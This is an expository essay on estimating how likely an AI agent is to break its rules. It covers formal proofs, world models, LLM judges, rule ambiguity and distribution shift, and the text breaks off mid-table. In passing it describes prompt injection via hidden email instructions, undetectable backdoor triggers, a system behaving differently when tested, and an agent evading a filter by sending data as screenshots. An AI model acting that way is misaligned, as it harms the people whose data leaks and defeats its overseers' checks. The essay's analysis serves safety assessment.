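# Estimating whether an AI system will keep to its rules, given its design and its environment

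## The question and where it came from

AI systems that act on their own, by sending messages, running programs or moving money, usually work under rules about what they must not do. Several fields have studied how likely a given system is to break a given rule. Computer scientists try to prove that a program cannot break it. Statisticians infer a failure rate from tests, and engineers in aviation and nuclear power combine the failure rates of parts into a figure for the whole aircraft or plant. Researchers worried about very capable AI wanted to know in advance whether a machine cleverer than its makers would stay harmless. In every case the answer depends partly on the system's design, which its makers know, and partly on the surroundings in which it will work, which they mostly don't know.

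Anyone who wants a number has to fix five things first. A is the system; knowing its architecture means knowing its components, how they connect, how its developers trained it and whether it keeps learning. C is the rule. T is the horizon, the stretch of time or number of tasks that the claim covers. E is the environment class. An environment is everything outside the system that supplies its inputs and responds to its actions, and E contains all the environments for which the claim should hold. L stands for the assumptions about learning, for instance that the system's internal settings stay frozen throughout T. The quantity is then

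P( A breaks C at least once within T | an environment in E, L )

where the vertical bar means "given". An event in which the system breaks the rule is a violation, and P is the violation probability.

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, all adding up to 1. A policy is a function that describes how a system behaves. It takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability distribution over its next action. The output is a distribution because language models usually choose their words partly at random. P therefore reflects chance both inside and outside the system.

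Suppose an AI agent, the records agent, does 1,000,000 tasks a month on a company's customer records and must not send personal data outside the company without permission. The agent is invented, and all its figures are illustrative. Assume every task has the same small chance p of a violation, regardless of what happens in the other tasks. The monthly violation probability, meaning the chance of at least one violation in a month, is then 1 − (1 − p)^1,000,000. If p is one in a million, this probability is 63%. To reduce it to 1%, p has to fall to about one in 100 million.

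### Worst case, average and single context

"An environment in E" is ambiguous, because E has many members and the agent may break its rules more often in some than in others. Let R(e) be the monthly violation probability in a particular environment e. The worst-case reading takes the largest R(e) in E. The average reading weights each R(e) by the probability of meeting that environment and adds up the results, so it needs a probability distribution over E. The single-context reading is R(e) for one environment of interest, such as a particular company with its mail system.

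These can rank two systems in opposite orders. Suppose a vendor sells the records agent to 1,000 companies, and an outsider sends one of them emails with hidden instructions to forward customer files. The first version of the agent is careful but obeys such instructions, while the second resists them but makes more ordinary mistakes with addresses.

| | Company with no attacker | Attacked company | Average over 1,000 companies | Worst case |
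|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 1% | nearly 100% | 1.1% | nearly 100% |
| Second version | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Counting incidents across all its customers, the vendor expects about 11 companies a month to suffer a violation with the first version and 50 with the second. A company under attack should clearly still want the second. The vendor's average also depends on the guess that attackers target one company in 1,000. If they target more than about one in 25, which they might well do once word spreads that the first version obeys them, the second version is better on average too.

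Tests on typical cases are evidence only about a system's average performance on the mix of cases tested. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Its failure rate in the same conditions is probably below one per million miles, but that figure may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Tests can also miss the worst case, and here the paper cites work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that someone plants in a model. A trigger can be cryptographically hard to find for anyone who does not already know it, so a model could pass every test and still fail whenever the attacker chose. Long testing can also miss failures that nobody planted. Evaluators worked on ChatGPT for months before its release,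 and users still got round its safety precautions within a day.

A worst-case figure is useful only once someone has specified which environments count. If E contains every conceivable environment, the largest value is 1 for most rules about outcomes, whatever the design. For example, any records agent will leak if an intruder reconfigures the mail server to send internal messages to strangers. The early debate over "provably safe" AI centered on much the same issue.

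### A proof about the machine or about the world

In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI), was working towards what he called Friendly AI, an advanced artificial general intelligence that would act for human benefit. He wanted mathematical proof to play a part in it. He aimed to prove what the machine was trying to do, given its knowledge, rather than that it would succeed in doing good. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) explained the distinction with Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Nobody can establish by inspecting Deep Blue that it will win, but inspection might show that it searches for winning positions and not for losing ones.

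The case for proof came from self-modification. An AI that improves itself might make a million changes to its own code, and it must avoid a catastrophic error in every one. As with the records agent, an independent one-in-a-million risk per change gives a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe. Yudkowsky had answered this in a 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints. He argued that if the axioms are consistent, a very long proof is as reliable as a short one, because the extra steps add no independent sources of failure. A computer chip is also almost perfectly deterministic, which makes it a good place for proofs. The outside world is not, but Yudkowsky and his co-authors argued that an agent whose tactic fails there can correct its picture of the world and try again.

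That last argument applies better to goals than to prohibitions. An agent that loses a chess game can play another, but a records agent that breaks its rule by mailing out ten thousand customer files can't undo the violation, even if its motives were sound and it learns from the mistake.

In March 2010, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the institute, discussed the gap between motives and results in a series of blog posts. His first draft of one post misdescribed the proposal. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that the proofs would concern only the AI's "cognitive processes", and Goertzel rewrote the post around the correction. The revised version, *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (Goertzel, 2010), distinguished an "internally" Friendly AI, whose reasoning provably keeps to its goal, from a "physically" Friendly one, whose effects on the world are actually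 good. In Goertzel's deliberately absurd example, if aliens destroyed any planet that produced a being with an IQ over 1,000, an internally Friendly AI would bring disaster even though its reasoning kept to its goal. Goertzel allowed that a proof about the physical world may rule out such cases, but only by an explicit assumption. Even then, the proof would be only as good as the science behind it, like a proof from nineteenth-century physics that nuclear weapons are impossible.

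The distinction also applies to the records agent. An internal property might be that the agent never chooses to send a file it believes is personal to an address it believes is external. But if the company directory still lists a contractor who left last year, the agent could check the directory, find the name and send the contractor a personal file. Personal data would then have left the company even though the internal property held.

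Cryptographers had already seen attackers get around a security proof. In 1979, as MIRI recounts, Michael Rabin proved that an attacker could decrypt messages in his encryption system only by factoring a very large number, a task mathematicians believe to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a text of the attacker's choosing. Others later broke into encryption systems by measuring how much power the computers used. Rabin's reasoning was correct, but his formal description of attackers left out these methods.

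Goertzel's own target was a system whose good behaviour is "statistically predictable", given what people know about the system and the world at the time. He wrote the problem as a pair of equations, which in a shorter notation are:

x′ = q(x, y)
y′ = r(x, y)

Here x is the present state of the system and y the present state of its single environment, while x′ and y′ are their states one step later. Each one's next state depends on the present state of both. The environment is partly random and nobody knows it fully. Goertzel added a goal G to maximise and a set of constraints C to obey, both defined on the sequence of environment states. Apart from the learning assumptions, this is nearly the modern question. Goertzel thought it uncomputably hard in general and asked instead which systems make it tractable. He suggested building a system that pursues G under C and also tries to keep its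 success at doing so easy to estimate. Designers would then aim for predictability, whereas Yudkowsky's approach would have them prove a property of the reasoning. Three days later Goertzel conjectured that one could prove a self-modifying AI "steadfast", meaning that it keeps its original goals, provided that a separate component judges those goals correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. He soon renamed the design GOLEM in *The GOLEM Eats the Chinese Parent* (2010).

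By 2012 Goertzel had given up on guaranteeing that an AI would be Friendly. *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (Goertzel and Pitt, 2012) listed three obstacles to a proof. The mathematics would probably need dramatic advances in several branches at once. The goal would need a formal definition, but moral philosophers have long tried and failed to formalise human morality. A proof that depended on the physical environment would also need a formal description of that environment, but the world is enormously complex and physics has no complete and consistent theory. Goertzel and Pitt instead proposed "biasing the odds", with measures such as keeping the early stages of self-improvement slow and closely involving humans in them. They hoped this would produce systems "significantly more likely than not" to be Friendly. Goertzel also favoured studying early systems empirically,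 according to extracts in the Overcoming Bias blog post *Goertzel on Friendly AI*.

"More likely than not" is a loose statement about probability, and it sets a strikingly low bar for a machine that might endanger everybody. The obstacles are also smaller for a modest rule than for Friendliness as a whole. Defining "personal data sent outside without permission" well is hard, but it doesn't require settling ethics first, and the relevant environment is a company's mail system rather than the whole physical universe.

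### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues, writing twelve years later, in effect gave each of the three obstacles a component of its own. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The verifier is the procedure that checks the system against the specification, using the world model to work out consequences. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee built from these parts, on three conditions:

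- The specification expresses society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier's guarantee is that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers every potential future effect of the system and its environment that bears on the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of caution.

In symbols, π is the system's policy and m is the world model. For each state of the world and each action, m returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system then observes. The specification ψ assigns each pair (π, m) a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if V's output falls in a permissible set. For the records agent, ψ(π, m) could be the monthly violation probability, and the permissible set could be 0 to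 1%.

People often have no sound basis for assigning probabilities to what an attacker or a customer will do. Because m returns a set of distributions, the modeller can list the possible behaviours without weighting them. The verifier then has to check the specification against each one, which is a worst-case analysis. Where probabilities do make sense, the modeller can use a distribution over world models and get an average. One guarantee can combine both approaches. Since π takes the whole history of observations and actions as its input, it already includes anything the system learns from its own experience. The assumptions L have to cover changes from outside, such as a developer retraining the system halfway through the month.

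With these parts in place, the old question of whether an AI is Friendly becomes how likely it is to break its rules and what likelihood society will accept. Other kinds of engineering also came to measure safety this way. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that the rate is now below 0.4% per decade. A regulator can set a limit on the probability of failure and then dispute the assumptions behind a developer's estimate.

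The definition allows guarantees of different strengths. The strongest is a formal proof that the system meets the specification for all inputs. Suppose a small program sits between the records agent and the mail server and stops every outgoing message that lacks a permission code. An engineer might prove that no personal data leaves by email in the world model, whatever the agent writes, so the violation probability in that model is zero. A sound upper bound is weaker. The verifier might show that the probability is at most one in 100 million per task, without finding its exact value. If neither is available, or if nobody can define the harm formally, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimated upper bound that converges on the right value with more computing time.

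That last form calls for caution, because a search that would eventually cover every possible input may have covered very few of them by the day the company must decide whether to switch the agent on. The paper reflects this in its ranking of verifiers, which runs from level 0 to level 10, and holds that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 8, a converging method also comes with a formula for how much it has left uncovered after a finite run.

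Even a perfect proof covers only the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how far its guarantee extends to reality. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For the records agent, with a million tasks as the steps and ε at one in a million, this bound is 37%, which allows a violation probability of up to 63%. An agent with no proof and a one-in-a-million failure rate per task does no worse than that bound. The rule is pessimistic, since most errors in a model of office email would do no harm. Still, to get the monthly violation probability down to 1% this way, the company would need a model that errs at most once in 100 million tasks, and gathering evidence for that looks about as hard as gathering it for the agent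 directly. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to such worries that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world that may be false, and that a world model at least puts them in writing, which is true but doesn't reduce ε.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, has funded research along these lines since mid-2024. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as of May 2026, gives an example of a specification: an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. That comparison could change whether the records agent passes, since human clerks also misdirect files. The programme cancelled its machine-learning strand and moved £18 million into tools for formal modelling and verification. ARIA (2025) explained that many of the capabilities the cancelled strand would have developed now seemed likely to arrive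 "by default". The programme now concentrates on checking things that AI systems produce, such as hardware designs and finished code, which is easier to verify than the policy of an agent that keeps acting.

Others are still pursuing guarantees for agents themselves. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn their own world models in a form that can be formally analyzed, and that detect and correct departures from the specification as they run. For *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), Dantas and Nowroozi searched six databases in May 2026 for work on specification, verification and enforcement for agents built on language models. They found no system that gives a formally grounded guarantee for an agent's plan over a whole task.

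## Turning a rule into an event that can be checked

Proofs and tests both need a specification precise enough for a procedure to decide whether a system broke it. The simplest kind is a function on a trace, which is an ordered record of what the system observed and did. The function returns 1 if the trace contains a violation and 0 if it doesn't. The violation probability is the chance that the system produces a trace that scores 1.

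For the records agent, someone has to turn "personal data", "outside the company" and "without permission" into tests that a program can run on a log. An engineer might count every field in the customer table as personal, every address off the company's domain as outside, and only a code issued before the message as permission. Each choice changes the violation probability even though the agent stays the same. Under these tests, a message to a contractor with a company address would not count as a violation. The log also has to contain the evidence the tests need. If managers sometimes give permission by phone, a message they approved that way will look like a violation.

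### Actions, consequences and deadlines

"Never send a customer file to an outside address" is a rule on actions, so compliance can be checked from the agent's outputs alone. An agent could keep that rule and still break a rule on consequences, such as "Never cause a customer's data to reach a stranger", by saving a file to a shared folder that outsiders can open. Checking the rule on consequences requires a world model because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a verifier without one can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs.

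They illustrate the difficulty with a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The developer could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. Writing the rule for the whole system, rather than for one component, sometimes helps. Engineers can define a collision with a pedestrian, even though nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising a pedestrian in any image. For the records agent, the equivalent would be a rule about what leaves the company's network, by email or any other route.

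Computer scientists often write rules about sequences of events in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and F means "at this step or some later one". The records agent's rule on actions becomes:

G ¬(sends personal data ∧ recipient is outside ∧ no permission)

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In plain words, there is never a step at which the agent sends personal data outside without permission. A duty looks different. Suppose the agent must keep sending its logs to an auditor:

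G F (sends logs to auditor)

This reads "always eventually", meaning that at every point, another delivery to the auditor is still to come. A single bad step proves a violation of the first formula, whatever the agent does later. No finite trace can prove a violation of the second, since an agent that has sent nothing for a year might still send its logs tomorrow. To get an event that can happen within the horizon T, the company has to add a deadline, such as "at every point, a delivery follows within seven days", so that a week without a delivery is a violation.

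Some temporal logics can state the probability limit as well. In probabilistic computation tree logic, one of those that Dalrymple and colleagues mention, the company's target for the agent might be:

P≤0.01 [ F≤1,000,000 violation ]

With each step standing for one task, this means that the probability of a violation within 1,000,000 tasks is at most 1%.

A few rules, which logicians call hyperproperties, can't be checked on a single trace. For example, to check the rule "Nothing an outsider receives may depend on a customer's health record", a tester has to compare pairs of runs that differ only in the health record.

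### Expected violations and the chance of any

Researchers who train agents by trial and error often limit violations in another way, with a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is a model in which the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each step earns a reward. The constrained version also gives each step a cost and sets a budget d:

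maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E[ ] means the expected value, the average over everything that might happen. If each violation counts as 1 and everything else counts as 0, the constraint limits the expected number of violations.

Suppose the company sets d at one violation a month, and the records agent has the one-in-a-million rate per task from the earlier example. The expected number of violations a month is exactly 1, so the agent meets the budget. But the probability of at least one violation in a month is still 63%, far above a 1% limit.

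The chance of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, so tightening the budget to 0.01 guarantees the 1% limit. But an agent can meet the 1% limit and still exceed the budget. For example, an agent with a 0.5% chance each month of a fault that leaks 10,000 files, counted as 10,000 violations, meets the 1% limit but leaks 50 files a month on average. A company that cares about how much data leaks, as well as whether any does, needs both limits.

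With n tasks and a rate of p per task, the expected number is np. For independent tasks and small p, the earlier formula for the chance of at least one violation comes very close to 1 − e^(−np). For the records agent this gives:

| Rate per task | Expected violations a month | Chance of at least one in a month | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
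| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 70% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1.0% | 11% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The two middle columns are easy to confuse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, consider a model that answers a million queries a day (n), with a one-in-a-million chance of harm on each (p). They approximate the chance of at least one harmful output by np, which gives 1. That is the correct expected number of harmful outputs, but it is too high for the probability of at least one. The approximation is accurate only when np is well below 1.

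Clustering leaves the expected number of violations at np but lowers the chance of at least one. Suppose the agent's only weakness is a confusing email template that causes 100 violations whenever it appears. If the agent averages one violation a month, the template appears in about one month in 100, so the monthly probability of a violation is about 1%, rather than the 63% it would be if violations were independent. Converting a per-task rate into a monthly risk therefore requires knowing, or assuming, how much violations cluster.

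### When the judge makes mistakes

A million logs a month are too many for people to read, so the company needs an automated judge, usually another language model, to flag violations. Researchers also use such judges. Angell and colleagues, for example, count an output as harmful if a judge model scores it at 0.75 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. This method directly estimates the probability that the judge will report a violation, which may differ a lot from the probability that a violation will occur.

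Suppose the records agent's true violation rate is 1 in 100,000 tasks, and the judge catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean tasks. In a month of 1 million tasks, the agent commits about 10 violations. The judge flags 9.5 of them on average, along with about 1,000 clean tasks. About 99% of the flags are false, and a company that treated the flag rate as the violation rate would overestimate violations by a factor of about 100.

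If the company knows the judge's error rates, it can correct for them. Let s be the share of violations that the judge catches, a the share of clean cases it wrongly flags, and f the share of all cases it flags. Then f = sp + a(1 − p), and solving for the true rate p gives:

p = (f − a) / (s − a)

Here f is 0.100949%, and the formula gives 1 in 100,000. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

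The formula fails completely if s equals a, because the judge then flags clean cases as often as violations and its flags carry no information. For rare violations it breaks down long before that. Suppose the company believes that a is 0.1% and the real figure is 0.101%. The corrected estimate comes out at twice the true rate. If the real figure is 0.099%, the estimate is negative. Chance alone causes trouble too, even with a known exactly. The number of flags varies from month to month by about 32 either way, so one month's count can't distinguish ten violations from none. (How many cases a test needs is a matter for the section on testing.)

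A better plan in this range is to have people check the thousand or so flagged cases. If they find nine or ten real violations, the company divides that count by 0.95 to allow for the ones the judge missed. It can measure the judge's 95% detection rate by planting known violations in the logs, but only if these are about as hard to spot as the real ones. They may well not be, because an engineer inventing test leaks will tend to think of obvious ones, and an agent under attack may leak data in a form that neither the engineer nor the judge expected.

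### Rules that need interpretation

All of this assumes that each trace has a right answer, which the judge either finds or misses. But many rules people want for AI systems use words like "harm", and careful readers disagree about whether a trace breaks such a rule. For these rules, s and a have no definite values until someone chooses an interpretation.

One way to pin "harm" down is through causation, and Dalrymple and colleagues point to formal proposals by Beckers and others. The basic move is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the system had acted differently. Suppose the records agent mails a customer's address to a marketing firm that bought the same address last week. The agent has broken its rule on actions, but the customer is arguably no worse off. The simple comparison gives odd results when there are two culprits. If two agents leak the same file on the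 same morning, the customer would have been exposed without either one, so neither seems to have caused the harm. More elaborate definitions of causation can handle such cases. They still need a model of what would have happened otherwise, which no log contains, and a choice of what to compare with. (A Bayesian method, which comes up later, instead learns a harm variable from data.)

Engineers can also replace the vague word with a proxy that is easier to measure. The risk is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If the company trains the records agent to avoid triggering a filter that looks for account numbers, the agent may learn to send them as screenshots. A more cautious rule, such as "no attachments to outside addresses", is simple to check and harder to get around, but it also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

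A third option is to keep several readings and give each a weight. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a guarantee to use such a distribution over specifications. Suppose lawyers are 70% confident that customer numbers without names don't count as personal data. The agent's monthly violation probability is 0.2% if they are right and 6% if they are wrong. The weighted average is 1.94%, so the agent meets a 1% limit under the more likely reading but exceeds it on average. Averaging makes sense if a court will eventually settle the question. More testing of the agent won't shrink the gap between 0.2% and 6%, because the uncertainty is about what the rule means.

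*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when nobody settles in advance how a rule should be interpreted. The researchers told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus. GPT-4 locked them in the elevator to keep them safe, then later let them out, reasoning that holding them was now doing more harm than good. It is hard to say which of the two decisions, if either, broke the First Law.

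He and colleagues measure this kind of ambiguity by collecting verdicts from a set of "reasonable interpreters". If P(y) is the share of interpreters who return verdict y on a given scenario, their disagreement is the entropy of those shares:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

With logarithms to base 2, five judges who all agree score 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.72, and a three-to-two split scores 0.97. The experiment used five open-weight language models as judges, real chatbot conversations as scenarios, and 56 rules adapted from an earlier constitution for Anthropic's model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those 20, including a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one judge dissented in more than 85% of the conversations.

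On the five most contested rules, disagreement usually fell when the researchers gave every judge the same instruction for interpreting the rules, such as to stick narrowly to the text or follow its broad purpose. This makes the verdicts more repeatable but not necessarily correct. Narrow and broad readings sometimes gave opposite verdicts on the same conversation, so whoever writes the instruction partly decides the violation rate. He et al. also propose rewriting the rules to minimize disagreement in the most contentious scenario, with a penalty for unwieldy text.

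### How far judges agree on published rules

The companies that make the leading models rely heavily on their models' judgement, knowing that this makes violations harder to identify. Askell and Carlsmith accept in *Claude's Constitution* that judgement adapts better than rules to new situations, but "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic keeps bright lines for a few high-stakes matters, such as serious help with a bioweapons attack, and says one of their advantages is that they are easier to test.

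OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, separates a small set of hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from a larger set of defaults, which they can (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI, 2026). A trace used to check a default has to include the whole conversation, because an earlier instruction may have made the behaviour acceptable. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the values, minimising harm, combines the two types of rule from earlier in this section. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as covering both firm safety boundaries and the foreseeable consequences of what a model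 does.

Some of the changes apply directly to cases like the records agent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the new text with the old and finds that it puts more emphasis on private personal information when explaining the purpose of the top-level rules. OpenAI also added that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. That wording would cover a records agent that asked another company's agent to fetch the file, though a rule that mentions only sending might not.

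To get yes-or-no results from such a document, OpenAI researchers Guo and Wolfe (2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*) used AI models to help write 596 test prompts covering 225 clauses. Each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means in that case. A grader model scores each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the response counts as compliant if the median score is 6 or 7. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking's 11% failure rate isn't its probability of violating a rule in ordinary use, because the prompts aren't weighted by how often such situations arise or how much they matter. Lowering the pass mark to 5 could also raise compliance without any change in the models.

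Judges without case-by-case notes disagree a lot. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave three leading models of the time an earlier Model Spec and had them check 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Any two of them agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. The usual way to allow for lucky agreement is a kappa score:

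κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The three judges scored 0.42.

Most of the disputes Zhang and colleagues examined came from different readings of the rules, not from carelessness. In one, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge, o3, passed the response because it contained no falsehoods, while another, Claude 4 Sonnet, failed it for leaving out well-established science. The failure rate also depended heavily on how the researchers combined the judges' verdicts. In the scenarios where OpenAI's models differed most, all five failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time if one judge's objection was enough. These scenarios were built to force a choice between two values, so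 ordinary use should produce less disagreement.

Results since then depend heavily on the judges and on how narrow the question is. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on patching the safety of fine-tuned models, three judges were unanimous on only about 22% of some 280,000 responses, below the 25% expected from three coin tosses. Two of the judges were fairly small models, which probably explains part of this. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked for yes-or-no labels on one specified violation at a time, and its judge matched human annotators in 86.7% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71. For coding agents, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports strong agreement between AI judges and people on narrow checks, such as which files an agent read. The judges struggled to tell whether an agent had followed its instructions over a long log, which required tracking every action and its cumulative effect.

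Even a judge that disagrees with people in only 13% of cases can't by itself measure a violation rate of 1 in 100,000, the level required for the records agent. Raw agreement is also a poor guide when violations are this rare, because a judge that never flagged anything would be correct on 99.999% of the agent's tasks but have a kappa of zero.

Breaking a broad question into small ones seems to help. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), AI judges assessed software designs against itemised yes-or-no criteria, and nine separate judgements reached a kappa of 0.84, compared with 0.75 between two human reviewers. Software design is a different subject from conduct, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the Model Spec results, but the records agent's rule can be broken down in the same way. Instead of asking whether a message was sent "without permission", the company could ask whether a permission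 code existed, whether it named this recipient and whether it was issued before the message was sent. If its lawyers still can't agree on whether a general consent form counts, the company can check the log under both readings and report two monthly figures.

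## Choosing what to assume about the environment

A company that has decided how to judge the records agent's logs must also choose which environments to cover when it estimates how likely the agent is to break a rule. It can get a low estimate with little work by assuming that next month's tasks will be like last month's, but that assumption may be false. If it assumes only that attackers can send the agent emails, it will probably be right, but its upper bound on the chance of a violation may be close to 100%.

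### The same mix of tasks in tests and in use

The strongest assumption in common use is that test tasks and real tasks come from one fixed distribution. If each task is also a separate draw, statisticians call the tasks independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. The tested violation rate is then a fair estimate of the rate in use, and the only error left is the luck of the draw. (A system that can recognise a test may behave differently in it, a problem for the section on untested environments.)

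The drawback is that testers must match the proportions in which different kinds of task occur in the environment, as well as covering every kind. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a system that labels pictures of cats correctly 95% of the time and pictures of dogs 85% of the time. A tester who uses 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures will report 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cat pictures and 900 dog pictures will report 86%, even if neither makes a mistake. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the right figure there is 90.7%.

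Developers with many users can copy the proportions from real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes doing this by having a new model continue past conversations from some point onwards. The forecasts can go wrong because users' conversations have changed or because the simulated setting differs from the live one, and the largest errors came mainly from differences in the setting. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would still have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For the records agent, a test mail server that never delays or bounces a message could therefore distort the forecast more than a slightly old sample of tasks.

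If the assumption fails, the mix of incoming tasks should drift away from the mix in the tests, and a company can watch for that. When violations are rare, counting them would reveal the problem much later. Even if the test tasks come from the correct distribution, a finite sample can miss rare failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical chat model that goes wrong on one prompt in 100 million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred.

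### A stated operating domain

Makers of driverless cars can't say how often a car will meet each situation, so they state the limits of the conditions they designed it for. These conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, are called the operational design domain. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* sets out the state's rules for putting driverless cars into service. For most vehicles, the manufacturer must first test for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain. It must also certify that it designed the cars to be unable to drive themselves outside that domain, and describe how they react if they end up outside it anyway, for example by moving out of the traffic lanes.

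If testers have measured each kind of condition in a domain separately, a developer can claim that the violation rate stays below some figure everywhere inside it. The average rate still depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the records agent's domain includes plain messages, where it breaks its rule once in 10 million tasks, and long forwarded threads, where it does so once in 10,000. If threads make up 1% of tasks, the overall rate is about 1.1 in a million. If they make up 10%, it is about 10 in a million, even though every task is still inside the domain. Enforcing the domain's limits also costs money, since a filter that turns away 2% of tasks would leave the company's clerks with 20,000 to handle each month.

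*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes two ways that assumptions about the domain can fail. A car built for Europe may come across a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside its domain. It may also meet something inside the domain that the developer's model of it left out. The second failure is harder to catch because the car appears to be operating where it should.

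Waymo's driverless taxis have repeatedly had trouble with freeway construction. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, California, and another appeared to try to get past a highway patrol traffic break. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and fixes. The state barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway driving across the US (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had been using these freeways without drivers, but a road crew can close a lane overnight. Limiting a car to certain types of road works only if the car notices when a familiar road has changed.

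According to Automotive Fleet, California's regulator can now shrink an operating domain after a failure by limiting the fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather it operates in. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes operating domains for AI systems in general, defined by things such as their applications and users. This approach suits the records agent fairly well because a filter can check each task's language, attachment type and recipient before the agent starts. A general chatbot is much harder to confine because its users can change the subject at any time.

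### Two bounds for a limited shift

The company may accept that the tasks in use will differ from the tests, and assume only a limit on how much. Let t(x) be the share of test tasks that are of case x, and u(x) the share in use. Let g(x) be the probability that the agent breaks its rule on case x. The tested rate p and the rate in use q are then:

p = Σ t(x) g(x)
q = Σ u(x) g(x)

Here Σ means the sum over all cases. A common measure of the difference between two distributions is total variation distance:

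d = ½ Σ |u(x) − t(x)|

This is the share of tasks that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. Subtracting the tested rate from the rate in use gives:

q − p = Σ [u(x) − t(x)] g(x)

Cases that are more common in use than in the tests add to this sum, and cases that are less common reduce it. Leaving out the less common cases can only make the sum larger. Since g(x) is a probability and can't exceed 1, replacing it with 1 can only make the sum larger again. What remains is the total extra share of the cases that became more common, and this equals d. Therefore:

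q ≤ p + d

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same argument to limit false alarms from a detector of AI-written text.

The second bound limits each case separately. If no case is more than M times as common in use as in the tests, then u(x) ≤ M t(x) for every x, and:

q = Σ u(x) g(x) ≤ M Σ t(x) g(x) = Mp

Suppose the records agent's tested rate is exactly one in a million.

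| Assumption about the tasks in use | Highest possible rate per task | Expected violations a month, at most |
|---|---|---|
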